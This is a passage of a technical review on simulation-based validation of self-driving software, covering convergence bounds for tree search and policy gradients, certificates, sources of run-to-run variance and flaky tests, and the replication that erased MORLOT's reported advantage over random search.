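Trying every ending once would find the best reward in 65,536 trials. UCT also converges on this chain in the limit because, by Coquelin and Munos' argument, it visits every node infinitely often.

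A larger bonus reduces the number of trials needed, but not enough. Coquelin and Munos also analysed a bonus that grows with the fourth root of the number of visits, and gave a lower bound of 10<sup>156,837</sup> trials for 20 decisions. Their proof contains an error, because part of an exponent grows by one from each level to the next when it should double. With the correct exponent, their bound drops below a single trial. Orseau and Munos repaired the argument by starting from the doubling of visits, and the number of trials still grows as an exponential of an exponential of the depth. Their worked figure of 2<sup>1,024</sup> trials for 25 decisions is wrong, because their formula gives only 2<sup>16</sup> for 25 decisions and reaches 2<sup>1,024</sup> at 32. Applying their inequalities one level at a time gives a better lower bound of about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> trials for 25 decisions,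 while the full tree has only 34 million endings. Orseau and Munos also prove a similar result for the selection rule in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi.

A validation problem could have this structure. For example, a pedestrian who steps out at once might cause a fairly likely collision. Each moment of waiting would make the collision a little less likely, but waiting until the car has committed to a turn would make a much more likely collision possible. The search would keep returning to the early collision. Nobody has shown that real driving problems have this structure.

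The bound also doesn't apply directly to Lee and colleagues' solver, which finishes a trial with random choices whenever it adds a node and so can reach the best reward by luck. The search in the proof never does this. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) argues more generally that such worst-case results don't explain why UCT does well at Go with a limited number of iterations. The chain therefore shows that a search can converge in the limit and still perform hopelessly at any realistic budget, but not how often this happens.

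Coquelin and Munos describe a safer variant whose exploration bonus grows exponentially with the number of decisions still to come. It avoids the worst case on the chain, but even on a tree where one branch is plainly better, it samples both options at the first decision almost equally for a time that grows exponentially with the tree's depth.

### Newer rates for tree search

Recent analyses still use the polynomial bonus, including *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) and two earlier finite-budget analyses that it lists. For continuous actions, *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, 2025) proves that the error of a new algorithm shrinks at a rate of $n^{-\zeta}$, with $\zeta$ between 0 and 1/2. The algorithm repeatedly halves the range of actions and concentrates on the parts that look promising.

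That rate looks much better than an exponent of −1/500, but it relies on stronger assumptions. Dam's result requires bounded rewards, a fixed planning depth and a value function that doesn't fall abruptly near the best action. Adaptive stress testing normally violates the last assumption. The most likely failure tends to lie on the edge of the failure region, because moving towards likelier disturbances ends the failure. In the earlier example with failures at −2 and 3, the best disturbance is −2, and at −1.99 the score drops by the whole penalty. The rate also contains a constant that depends on the problem, so it doesn't give the error of a particular run.

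*Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) proves a bound for problems in which the planner observes only part of the state. The bound holds with a chosen probability at a finite budget. The main analysis holds fixed the partition that progressive widening has produced at some moment, because one of the theorems behind the bound assumes a fixed, finite number of branches. The detailed proof extends the argument to partitions that keep changing.

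### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods have long been known to approach a point where the gradient is zero, under suitable conditions, but that point may be the best policy, a local optimum or a plateau. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved a stronger result for tabular softmax policies, which store one number for every pair of state and action and convert the numbers into probabilities. Gradient ascent on these policies converges to the global optimum if the gradients are exact, the step size is small enough and the starting distribution gives every state a positive probability.

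The theorem gives no rate for this plain version, and the wait can be very long, as the title of *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) states. The formula for the gradient shows how progress can stall:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, d(s)\, \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a).$$

Here $V$ is the expected total reward, $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time the policy spends in state $s$, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the policy's probability of choosing action $a$ in that state, and $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of that action. Even when the advantage is large, the product is close to zero if the policy almost never visits the state or almost never chooses the action.

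Agarwal and colleagues give a worst-case example of vanishing gradients, a chain of $H + 2$ states with a single reward at the far end. If the chain is long enough and the policy chooses the correct action with a probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient's magnitude is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$. For $H = 600$ that is less than 10<sup>−71</sup>, although the policy is far from optimal. Algorithms that explore systematically can solve such chains in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with $H$.

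A neural solver in a driving simulator satisfies none of the theorem's three main assumptions.

It has no table, because the states and disturbances are continuous. For policies that can't represent every possible behaviour, Agarwal and colleagues compare the result with the best policy in the restricted class. Their bound on the shortfall of natural policy gradient, a relative of trust region policy optimization, is, without constants,

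$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{\delta}{(1-\gamma)^3}}, \qquad \delta = \kappa\,\delta_{\text{data}} + D_\infty\,\delta_{\text{class}}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of updates, $\delta_{\text{data}}$ is the error from limited data, $\delta_{\text{class}}$ is the approximation error from the limits of the policy class, and $\kappa$ measures how well the data cover the features the policy uses. The mismatch coefficient $D_\infty$ is large when the optimal policy spends time in states the starting distribution rarely includes. More updates shrink only the first term. Even with perfect data and the best possible coverage ($D_\infty = 1$), an approximation error of 0.0001 leaves a shortfall of about 10 at the crosswalk's discount factor of 0.99, where total reward runs from 0 to 100.

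The neural solver also has no exact gradients, so it estimates them from batches of simulations. Many batches contain no failures to learn from. If one trajectory in 10,000 fails, 95 percent of batches of 500 trajectories will contain no failures.

Assuming exact gradients removes much of this difficulty. In the tabular case, natural policy gradient needs at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ updates to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, regardless of the number of states. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon = 1$, the bound is 20,000 updates. But each update uses the exact advantage of every action in every state, and these advantages reflect even failures that no simulation has reached.

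A crosswalk simulation always starts in the same state, so its starting distribution leaves out every other state. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether plain gradient ascent still reaches the global optimum when states are left out, and they point out that the mismatch coefficient can then be infinite. Starting simulations from later states would improve the coverage. The backward algorithm from the Go-Explore study does this, but only along a failure that the engineer already has, so it makes only the area around that failure easier to search.

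### What finitely many simulations can exclude

Better algorithms can't remove the remaining uncertainty, because a black-box solver can use only the results of the simulations it has run. Suppose a run has tried 50,000 lists of disturbances and returned a collision. Now suppose a second car's software behaves identically on all 50,000 lists but also fails in a tiny region around a much more likely list that the run didn't try. With the same seed, the solver would run the same lists on both cars and return the same collision, even though the second car has a much more likely failure. The user therefore can't tell from the output which of the two cars was tested.

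*X-Armed Bandits* gives a related result for repeated choices among uncountably many options. Without assumptions about the payoffs, no strategy's average loss per trial, relative to the best option, approaches zero on every problem.

An assumption about smoothness changes this. Let $f$ be a score on the unit cube with $n$ dimensions, and suppose it changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any one coordinate. This makes $L$ a Lipschitz constant of $f$. Divide the cube into smaller cubes of side $h$ and simulate the centre of each one. Every point is within $h/2$ of a centre, so its score exceeds that centre's by at most $Lh/2$. To guarantee a gap of at most $\epsilon$, we therefore need $h = 2\epsilon/L$, and the number of simulations is

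$$\left(\frac{L}{2\epsilon}\right)^n.$$

In the worst case, no choice of points would work with fewer points. Suppose every simulated point has the same score. The smoothness assumption guarantees that $f$ is within $\epsilon$ of that score only inside a cube of side $2\epsilon/L$ around each point, and with fewer points these cubes can't fill the space. Outside the cubes, $f$ could have a peak more than $\epsilon$ above that score without violating the assumption.

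With $L/2\epsilon = 10$, covering two disturbance numbers takes 100 simulations, and covering the six numbers of a single crosswalk step takes a million. For all 300 numbers, even two points per dimension would take 2<sup>300</sup> simulations, the impossible count from the start of the crosswalk example. Real problems can take fewer simulations than the worst case, because a simulation with a very poor score rules out a larger neighbourhood, but a method that covers the space still has to handle all 300 dimensions.

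The score in adaptive stress testing has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it jumps at the edge of the failure region. The distance to failure may have one, and that is enough for a certificate. In the example with one disturbance, suppose a run has returned the failure at 3, and we know that the distance to failure changes by at most 1 when $x$ changes by 1. A likelier failure would have to lie between −3 and 3. At $x = 0$ the distance is 2, which rules out failures between −2 and 2. At $x = 2$ it is 1, which rules out those between 1 and 3. That leaves the stretch from −3 to −2, where a simulation at −2.5 ends in a likelier failure than the one at 3. The three simulations therefore show that 3 is only a local optimum. If the distance at −2.5 had instead been large enough to rule out the remaining stretch, they would have certified 3 as one of the most likely failures.

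The constant has to be valid. If an engineer estimates it as the steepest change seen among the simulations so far, the search can still miss a narrow failure between them. A valid constant has to come from analyzing the car's software and the physics, and software that switches between braking and not braking may have no useful constant.

### What a certificate costs

For a small model with a finite number of states and disturbances, dynamic programming finds the global optimum exactly. It works backwards from the end of the simulation. Let $W_t(s)$ be the highest log-likelihood with which a failure is still reachable from state $s$ at step $t$. It is zero if $s$ is a failure and minus infinity if the simulation has ended safely. Otherwise,

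$$W_t(s) = \max_x \left[\log p(x \mid s) + W_{t+1}(s')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows disturbance $x$. The value at the start is the log-likelihood of the most likely failure, so the gap of any run on the same model is known exactly.

The amount of computation depends on the number of states instead of the number of possible trajectories, which reduces it greatly, but it is still too much for the crosswalk. The positions and velocities of the pedestrian and the car take about six numbers. With 100 values for each, there are 10<sup>12</sup> states, and with ten values for each of the six disturbance numbers, there are a million disturbances per state. Fifty steps then require 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> evaluations, and any memory in the car's software adds more variables. The method also needs access to the state, which Lee and colleagues didn't have for ACAS X. A coarser grid requires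 less computation, but its optimum is a solution for the grid, not for the original simulation.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or an exhaustive check to establish that a model can't violate a requirement. If a run returns a collision with a log-likelihood of −90, and a verifier can prove that no collision has a log-likelihood above −88, then the result is within 2 of the highest possible value, and no other collision is more than about seven times as likely. Lee and colleagues describe several such tools, including probabilistic model checking, which examines all the states and paths of a discrete model, and theorem provers for hybrid systems, which can also handle continuous motion. Some of these tools return a counterexample when the property is false, but when an automated prover finds no proof, the property may be either true or false.

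These methods have difficulty with large, complicated state spaces, so engineers often simplify the model or verify only part of the system. A certificate for a simplified model applies to the original simulation only if the simplification doesn't remove any possible failures. If an engineer leaves out sensor noise to make the proof feasible, for example, the proof doesn't rule out collisions caused by sensor noise.

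## Where differences between runs come from

Engineers can rarely prove that a run in a driving simulation found the best solution, so they mostly judge the run by its result. A second run may return a different result, partly because the solver makes random choices. The simulator and the computer can also introduce differences, and fixing the solver's seed doesn't remove these.

### One seed through a run

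A policy-gradient solver uses its random number generator at several points. The generator sets the network's initial weights, which determine where the first disturbances are centred, and then supplies the random part of every disturbance in the first batch. Proximal policy optimization usually splits the batch into smaller groups and goes through them several times in random order, so the generator also affects how the network learns from the trajectories. The updated network then produces the next batch.

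A solver generates its own training data, so an unlucky start changes the data it learns from afterwards and can have lasting effects. An image classifier trained on a fixed set of photographs, by contrast, has the same data however training begins.

The earlier example with one disturbance, where the system fails at −2 or below and at 3 or above, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the policy starts with a centre of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 2.3 percent of its draws fall in the left failure region and 0.13 percent in the right one. Left failures are therefore 17 times as common, and only about one run in 18 samples a right failure first. If the update after that failure moves the centre to 1, the odds reverse, with 2.3 percent of draws falling on the right and 0.13 percent on the left. If a run instead samples a left failure first and its centre moves to −1, 16 percent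 of draws fall on the left and 0.003 percent on the right. The two runs may have been identical up to a single draw, but they are now moving towards different local optima.

The initial weights can shift these odds before the first draw. If they set the centre at 0.5 instead of 0, half of all runs reach the right failure first.

Tree search has no weights to initialise, but the first few disturbances it samples have a similar effect. With the widening parameters of the Go-Explore crosswalk study, a node with 100 visits has tried only five disturbances, and another seed would have drawn a different five. If a random rollout from one of them ends in a collision, the average for that branch rises and the search visits it more often.

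Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to initialization and can converge to suboptimal policies "without diagnostic indication".

### Four sources of variation

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) separates randomness in an algorithm from variability in the infrastructure that runs it. Dividing the causes further is useful for validation runs because each cause needs a different remedy.

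| Source | What varies | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Solver randomness | Initial weights, sampled disturbances, order of training batches | Set the solver's seed |
| Initial conditions | Number, position and speed of other road users at the start | Record and restore the full starting state |
| Simulator nondeterminism | Length of physics steps, order of parallel tasks | Fixed time step and synchronous mode, which may not be enough |
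| Hardware arithmetic | Order of additions, and therefore rounding | Same program, machine and order of execution |

Initial conditions can vary without the engineer noticing. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, doesn't record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it actually placed in the scene. Two simulations with the same configuration file could therefore start with different traffic. Such a difference may also change the correct answer, as it did when the pedestrian in the Go-Explore study started further from the car's lane. Runs with different initial conditions are searches of different problems, so the spread in their results isn't purely run-to-run variance.

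Simulators sometimes include randomness on purpose, for example to make an animal's movements unpredictable. Adaptive stress testing can treat this randomness as a disturbance and include it in the likelihood. If the solver doesn't control the randomness, replaying the same list of disturbances no longer reproduces the same trajectory.

Unintended randomness is harder to control. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, trace several of its causes to software designed for video games. A game engine alternates between calculating the physics and drawing the picture. To keep a game smooth on slow computers, many engines use the duration of the previous frame as the length of the next physics step, so a busy processor changes the simulated motion. Engines also split work into threads, tasks that run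 in parallel and may finish in a different order each time, depending on how the operating system schedules them. A car at 25 miles per hour covers 56 centimetres in a 0.05-second step, so it stops that much further on if its brake command arrives one step late.

The order of arithmetic operations can add much smaller differences. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. As Chance and colleagues explain, this rounding doesn't cause nondeterminism by itself, because the same operations in the same order always give the same error. But parallel hardware may change the order. The resulting difference can then grow. An error of 10<sup>−16</sup> that doubles at every step exceeds 1 after 54 steps. Even a tiny difference can matter immediately if the two results fall on either side of a threshold in the car's software, such as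 the distance at which the car brakes. The same rounding affects the solver when a graphics processor adds up the gradients from a batch.

### How often the same simulation ends differently

Chance and colleagues measured the effect in CARLA. They ran six scenes at a T-junction, with cars and pedestrians on prescribed paths, 1,000 times each with a fixed physics step. They also loaded the processor and graphics card artificially, up to 95 percent of capacity. For each road user and moment, they computed the standard deviation of the position across repeats. The table shows the largest value in each scene.

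| Scene | All conditions | Before any collision, load up to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars that collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | under 10<sup>−9</sup> cm |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision (two scenes) | under 10<sup>−9</sup> cm | under 10<sup>−9</sup> cm |

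The largest deviations come after a collision. Adaptive stress testing avoids them because it ends the simulation when a collision occurs. The deviations of 3 and 7 centimetres under heavy load are more relevant, since engineers who run many simulations in parallel can easily push a computer's load above 75 percent.

A few centimetres matter more in these searches than in ordinary tests, because the most likely collision is usually one that barely happens. If the car overlaps the pedestrian's position by half a centimetre in such a collision, and the overlap varies between replays with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, about 31 percent of replays would end without a collision.

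Large deviations can also be rare. In preliminary tests by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 repeats agreed almost perfectly, while three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, the chance of seeing no such deviation is 97 percent in ten replays and 74 percent in 100.

Differences in position matter to an engineer mainly when they change the result of a test. Software engineers call a test *flaky* if it can both pass and fail when nothing has changed. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with a learned driving system whose randomness they could control. They counted eight types of violation, such as collisions and running red lights, and called a scenario potentially flaky if any count changed between repeats. Forty scenarios (31 percent)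 were potentially flaky. Collisions with other vehicles varied the most.

Osikowicz and colleagues also ran 200 scenarios ten times each in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, and every repeat was identical. The driving system and scenarios were different and simpler, so this isn't a direct comparison of the two simulators, but it shows that exact repetition is possible. Even in MetaDrive, they had to re-initialise the environment before each scenario, because it didn't start properly when they ran several in a row.

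Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that the share of tests that both pass and fail when repeated varies widely between setups. They built five setups from two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG, and several driving systems and test generators. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four setups and 100 for the slowest, and ran each test ten times. In a BeamNG lane-keeping setup without other cars, about 1 percent of tests both passed and failed. In another BeamNG setup, with other vehicles and varied conditions, the share was 74 percent for the requirement to keep a safe distance from other vehicles.

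To see how this affects a search, Amini and colleagues then compared a random search that ran each test once with one that ran each test ten times and kept the worst result. Each version made 20 searches of 50 tests. For lane keeping in the more varied BeamNG setup, the single-run version found 240 failing tests and the ten-run version found 669. With a deterministic simulator, the nine extra runs would have found nothing new. The tests that could fail therefore did so only about a third of the time on average.

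Some of their other figures are hard to reconcile. In a CARLA setup, the ten-run search found 645 tests that violated the safe distance, and the single-run search found none. But in the earlier experiment with that setup, only 66 of 1,000 tests changed verdict over ten runs. If so few tests are flaky, most of the 645 should fail every time, and a single run of each should have found them.

Like the ten-run search, a solver that keeps the best trajectory it has found is likely, over thousands of simulations, to keep a collision that happened partly by luck and may not happen again on replay. A nondeterministic simulator also impairs learning. Lee and colleagues' tree search identifies each state by the list of disturbances that led to it, so with such a simulator one node mixes several states.

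Researchers have often discarded flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports removing 1 to 5 percent of its tests for this reason, and *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that few other remedies exist. One is to run tests on two simulators and trust the results more when both agree.

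Discarding flaky tests during a failure search is risky because it may remove real borderline failures. Two researchers in the study by Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests. Only one test contained something physically impossible, a street that vanished under the car. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning around. The other 28 showed ordinary driving with small differences between runs, which in some tests determined whether the car hit another vehicle.

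### Separating the solver from the simulator

If five runs return five different scores, the scores alone don't show whether the solver or the simulator caused the spread. Let $Y$ be the outcome and $S$ the solver seed, and let the simulator have a separate source of randomness, which may be a seed of its own or the timing of its threads. The law of total variance then gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_S\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid S)\big].$$

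The first term measures how much the average outcome differs between solver seeds. The second measures the spread that remains when the solver seed is fixed and only the simulator varies.

For example, let $Y$ be 1 if the returned list of disturbances causes a collision when an engineer replays it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose half the solver seeds lead to a list that always causes a collision, and the other half to a list that causes one in 30 percent of replays. The overall collision rate is 65 percent, and the variance of $Y$ is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Of this, 0.1225 comes from the difference between the two lists and 0.105 from randomness in the simulator.

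A nested experiment can estimate both parts. The engineer repeats the search with $m$ solver seeds and replays each returned list $r$ times. It is important to replay the stored numbers and not the trained network, since the network could react to small changes in the simulation and choose other disturbances. Let $s_i^2$ be the variance among the replays of run $i$, and $V$ the variance of the $m$ run averages. The estimates are

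$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^2, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{solver}} = V - \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{sim}}}{r}.$$

The subtraction is necessary because averaging over $r$ replays doesn't remove all the simulator noise. Suppose five runs with ten replays each give $V = 130$ and an average replay variance of 300. The solver's part is then 130 − 300/10 = 100. With only one replay per run, the variance between runs would have been about 400, and attributing all of it to the solver would have overstated the solver's part by a factor of four. If the estimate is negative, the solver's part is too small for the experiment to detect.

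Replays alone can't measure how the simulator's randomness affected the search. A chance collision in the second batch changes what the solver learns next, so two searches with the same solver seed can still end in different basins of attraction. The nested experiment includes this effect in the solver's variance. To measure it separately, the engineer has to repeat the whole search with the solver seed fixed. This takes far more computation than a replay, which is a single simulation. A search in the Go-Explore study took 50,000 simulations.

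When comparing two methods of generating scenarios, Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running each generated scenario about ten times and also repeating each method, if the budget allows both.

Fixing every seed helps with debugging because it lets an engineer reproduce a failure. It doesn't make the result more reliable, because the run still returns only one of the outcomes that different seeds could produce. Repeating the run with the same seeds hides the others from the engineer.

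### Equal scores, different failures

Two runs can score nearly alike but find different failures, as in the earlier crosswalk example, and the variance of the score doesn't capture that difference. Scores can also differ when the failure is the same. In the scenario that Osikowicz and colleagues found most variable, a software bug made the car drive through a street barrier in every repeat, but CARLA's collision sensor recorded from zero to five collisions. In another scenario, where the car met a red car at a four-way stop, the outcome itself varied. The car passed safely in some repeats and hit the red car in others. In the rest, the two cars blocked each other, once with further collisions that involved a motorcyclist. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that tiny differences in the vehicles' positions grew into these different outcomes.

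To measure the spread in failures, an engineer can sort the results into kinds under a stated rule. If $p_k$ is the probability that a run returns kind $k$, then two independent runs return different kinds with probability

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

Suppose half of the runs on the crosswalk return a pedestrian who darts forward, 30 percent return an error in measured position, and 20 percent return an error in measured velocity. The probability that two runs return different kinds of failure is then 0.62, even if all the scores are equal. "No failure" can count as its own kind. This probability equals the sum of the variances of the yes-or-no variables "this run returned kind $k$", so the law of total variance can also divide it between solver and simulator.

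### Seed studies in reinforcement learning generally

Most measurements of seed effects come from training controllers, such as policies that make a robot walk or a car drive, rather than from searching for failures. The size of the spread between seeds doesn't carry over to validation, because a controller's score is usually an average over many episodes, whereas a validation run returns its single best trajectory.

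Henderson and colleagues raised this concern in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), as did Agarwal and colleagues in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). Recent studies still cite both papers as reasons to report uncertainty across seeds.

Faster simulators now allow much larger tests. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks with 20 seeds per pairing, for a total of 1,280 runs of 500 million steps each. They measured the half-width of the 95 percent confidence interval as a percentage of the average score. Across tasks, the half-width fell from about 90 percent with two seeds to 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30 percent with 20 seeds. If these are ordinary *t* intervals, a half-width of 30 percent with 20 seeds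 corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 64 percent of the average score.

On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. Tomilin and colleagues attribute the wide intervals on the hardest tasks to occasional runs that learn nothing useful. Small samples easily miss such runs. If one run in ten fails, a sample of three has a 73 percent chance of containing no failures.

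In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained driving controllers in MetaDrive to earn reward while keeping the cost of collisions within a budget. They call an episode catastrophic if its cost exceeds four times the budget. On the hardest setting, their method reduced the share of catastrophic episodes from 31.6 to 19.4 percent.

Tetteh and Fleming compared two independently trained sets of controllers with the same effective configuration. The shares differed by 7.5, 6.8 and 8.2 points on the easy, medium and hard settings. For the four seeds that appeared in both sets on the hard setting, the difference was 11.5 points, almost as large as the improvement. Using the same seeds therefore didn't reproduce the results. One possible reason is that MetaDrive can redraw the traffic at every reset independently of the scenario seed. Tetteh and Fleming prevented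 this in their evaluation by fixing the traffic and creating a new simulator for each episode. Their confidence interval for the improvement, based on ten seeds per method, runs from 3.2 to 21.8 points, so they consider its direction detectable but its size imprecise.

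## How much repeated runs have differed in published tests

Researchers repeat validation searches less often than controller training, but two groups have each run the same driving test many times. The first group concluded that reinforcement learning found violations of clearly more requirements than random search did. The second group repeated the test with one setting corrected and found no difference between the two methods.

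### The original MORLOT test

*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) introduced MORLOT, a solver that tries to violate several requirements in one run. The system under test was TransFuser, a neural network that drives a car in the CARLA simulator. At each step, the solver makes a small change to the car in front, the pedestrian, the weather, the fog or the light. For most requirements, its reward grows as TransFuser gets closer to a violation, and the reward for a violation itself is 1,000,000. The reward does not include likelihood, so this is falsification rather than adaptive stress testing.

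Haq and colleagues ran each method ten times on each of three routes, for four hours per run. The table shows how many of the ten runs violated each requirement, with MORLOT's count first and random search's second.

| Violation | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the lane | 5 / 1 | 10 / 8 | 0 / 0 |
| Hitting the car in front | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Hitting the pedestrian | 10 / 7 | 8 / 3 | 9 / 6 |
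| Hitting a static object | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Not finishing the route in time | 5 / 8 | 1 / 6 | 6 / 3 |
| Breaking a traffic rule | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 0 |

MORLOT's runs differed a good deal. On the straight route, the ten runs together violated five requirements, but only one run committed the traffic-rule violation, so at most one run can have found all five. By the same reasoning, at most one run can have found the full set on the left turn, and at most two on the right turn. Haq and colleagues recommend running MORLOT several times if there is time.

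When each MORLOT run was paired with each random search run, the MORLOT run violated more requirements in 91 to 99 percent of pairs, depending on the route and counting ties as half.

### The setting behind the advantage

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, reran MORLOT and random search with the original code. They ran each method 20 times on each route, again for four hours per run.

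In the code they found a switch named "RL" that the documentation had not originally mentioned. With the switch off, the program uses the simulator's sensors to detect collisions and lane departures. With it on, which is the default, random search has to rely on the distances between objects. In most collisions that distance came close to zero without reaching it, so the program didn't count them. MORLOT lost nothing, because its code sets the distance to the violation threshold whenever a sensor detects a violation. (One later sentence in the paper reverses the two positions of the switch, but the results fit the description given here.)

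When Giamattei and colleagues ran random search with the switch on, it recorded no collision with the car in front in any of its 60 runs, as in the original test. With the switch off, it averaged 1.5 such collisions per run on the straight route, 9.2 on the left turn and 0.45 on the right turn. Haq and colleagues had explained the zeros by arguing that only MORLOT could control the car in front well enough to cause these collisions, but random search had probably caused unrecorded ones in the original test too.

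Once MORLOT and random search could both use the sensors, the difference between them disappeared. MORLOT averaged 6.15 violations per run on the straight route, compared with 6.20 for random search. The averages were 16.35 and 15.35 on the left turn, and 5.45 and 5.30 on the right turn. Every run of either method violated two to four of the six requirements. Statistical tests found no significant difference on any route.

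The original test also included two evolutionary search methods, and neither recorded a collision with the car in front. Giamattei and colleagues didn't rerun them, so it is unknown whether the same switch affected those results.

### How far the 20 runs spread

To include speed in the comparison, Giamattei and colleagues plotted the share of requirements violated against time and measured the area under the curve, scaled to a maximum of 1. A run scores high if it violates many requirements early. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 20 runs.

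| Route | MORLOT | Random search with sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.52 ± 0.22 | 0.57 ± 0.20 |
| Left turn | 0.64 ± 0.12 | 0.67 ± 0.12 |
| Right turn | 0.60 ± 0.18 | 0.56 ± 0.21 |

The methods differ by 0.03 to 0.05, while runs of the same method typically differ from their mean by 0.12 to 0.22. Even 20 runs leave some doubt about which method is better. On the straight route, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the difference extends from 0.18 in favour of random search to 0.08 in favour of MORLOT. The data therefore rule out a large advantage for MORLOT, but they don't prove that the methods are equally good.

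The averages can obscure how rare some violations were. On the straight route, MORLOT averaged 0.05 traffic-rule violations per run, which is one violation in 20 runs (0.05 × 20 = 1). Random search found none in 20 runs, so the two methods differed by a single violation on this requirement.

The 20 runs on the straight route had three lane departures in total (an average of 0.15 per run). At most three runs therefore had a departure, compared with five of ten in the original test. If the true rate were the same in both studies, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. This comparison was picked from 18 combinations of route and requirement because it stood out, so it is weak evidence that the two set-ups behaved differently.

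### Why MORLOT behaved like random search

MORLOT uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected future reward for each action in each state. The table helps only if MORLOT revisits states. Haq and colleagues describe dividing the road into a coarse grid so that similar positions would count as the same state. But Giamattei and colleagues report that the code represented each state as a string of 19 continuous values. The number of states in the table grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, so MORLOT rarely revisited a state.

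After finding the easy violations, MORLOT also tended to spend the rest of its four hours on a requirement it could hardly violate, which was to keep a distance from static objects. At each step it targets the unviolated requirement that gave the highest reward at the previous step. The distance to static objects often gave a high reward, but neither method ever made TransFuser hit one.

MORLOT barely learns, so it can't become trapped by what it has learned, and the spread across its runs mostly reflects random choices and variation in CARLA itself. Its repeats are therefore limited evidence about reinforcement learning. The second experiment by Giamattei and colleagues is more informative about the spread of a solver that does learn.

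### A solver that did learn

In the second experiment, the solver's only goal was to make TransFuser collide with the car in front. Giamattei and colleagues compared random search and Q-learning with a deep Q-network, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network so it can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. They again made 20 four-hour runs per method and route.

The deep Q-network caused about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight route and the right turn, and fewer on the left turn. All three differences were statistically significant. Q-learning did no better than random search anywhere, even with only one requirement to violate. The next table shows the area under the curve of collisions over time.

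| Route | Deep Q-network | Q-learning | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.38 ± 0.26 | 0.22 ± 0.20 | 0.19 ± 0.19 |
| Left turn | 0.32 ± 0.15 | 0.48 ± 0.20 | 0.51 ± 0.22 |
| Right turn | 0.34 ± 0.32 | 0.03 ± 0.09 | 0.06 ± 0.10 |

The deep Q-network has its clearest advantage on the right turn, and also its widest spread. Its standard deviation of 0.32 is almost as large as its mean of 0.34. A normal distribution with these values would put about 14 percent of runs below zero, which is impossible for an area of this kind, so the scores were probably lopsided, with many low ones and a few very high ones. Part of the spread comes from timing, since two runs with the same number of collisions get different areas if one finds them earlier.

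On the straight route, the deep Q-network's area is twice that of random search, but the difference isn't statistically significant. If the areas were roughly normally distributed, a comparison based on one run of each method would put random search first about 28 percent of the time. (The paper's text gives different percentages for some of these areas, such as 48 percent for the deep Q-network on the right turn, so their exact size is uncertain.)

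In the left turn, a learning solver did worse than random search. Its reward at each step was the inverse of the distance between the two cars, up to about 100, with 1,000,000 for a collision. The solver learned to steer the car in front back towards TransFuser, which reduced the distance over the four hours but rarely caused a collision. Under random search, the car in front mostly rolled straight ahead into an obstacle at the start of the curve, where it blocked the lane and TransFuser ran into it.

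This is the clearest published case here of a distance reward misleading a validation search, because Giamattei and colleagues measured distance and collisions separately. The same reward worked on the right turn, where steering towards TransFuser also sent the car in front into roadside obstacles and left its tail in TransFuser's lane.

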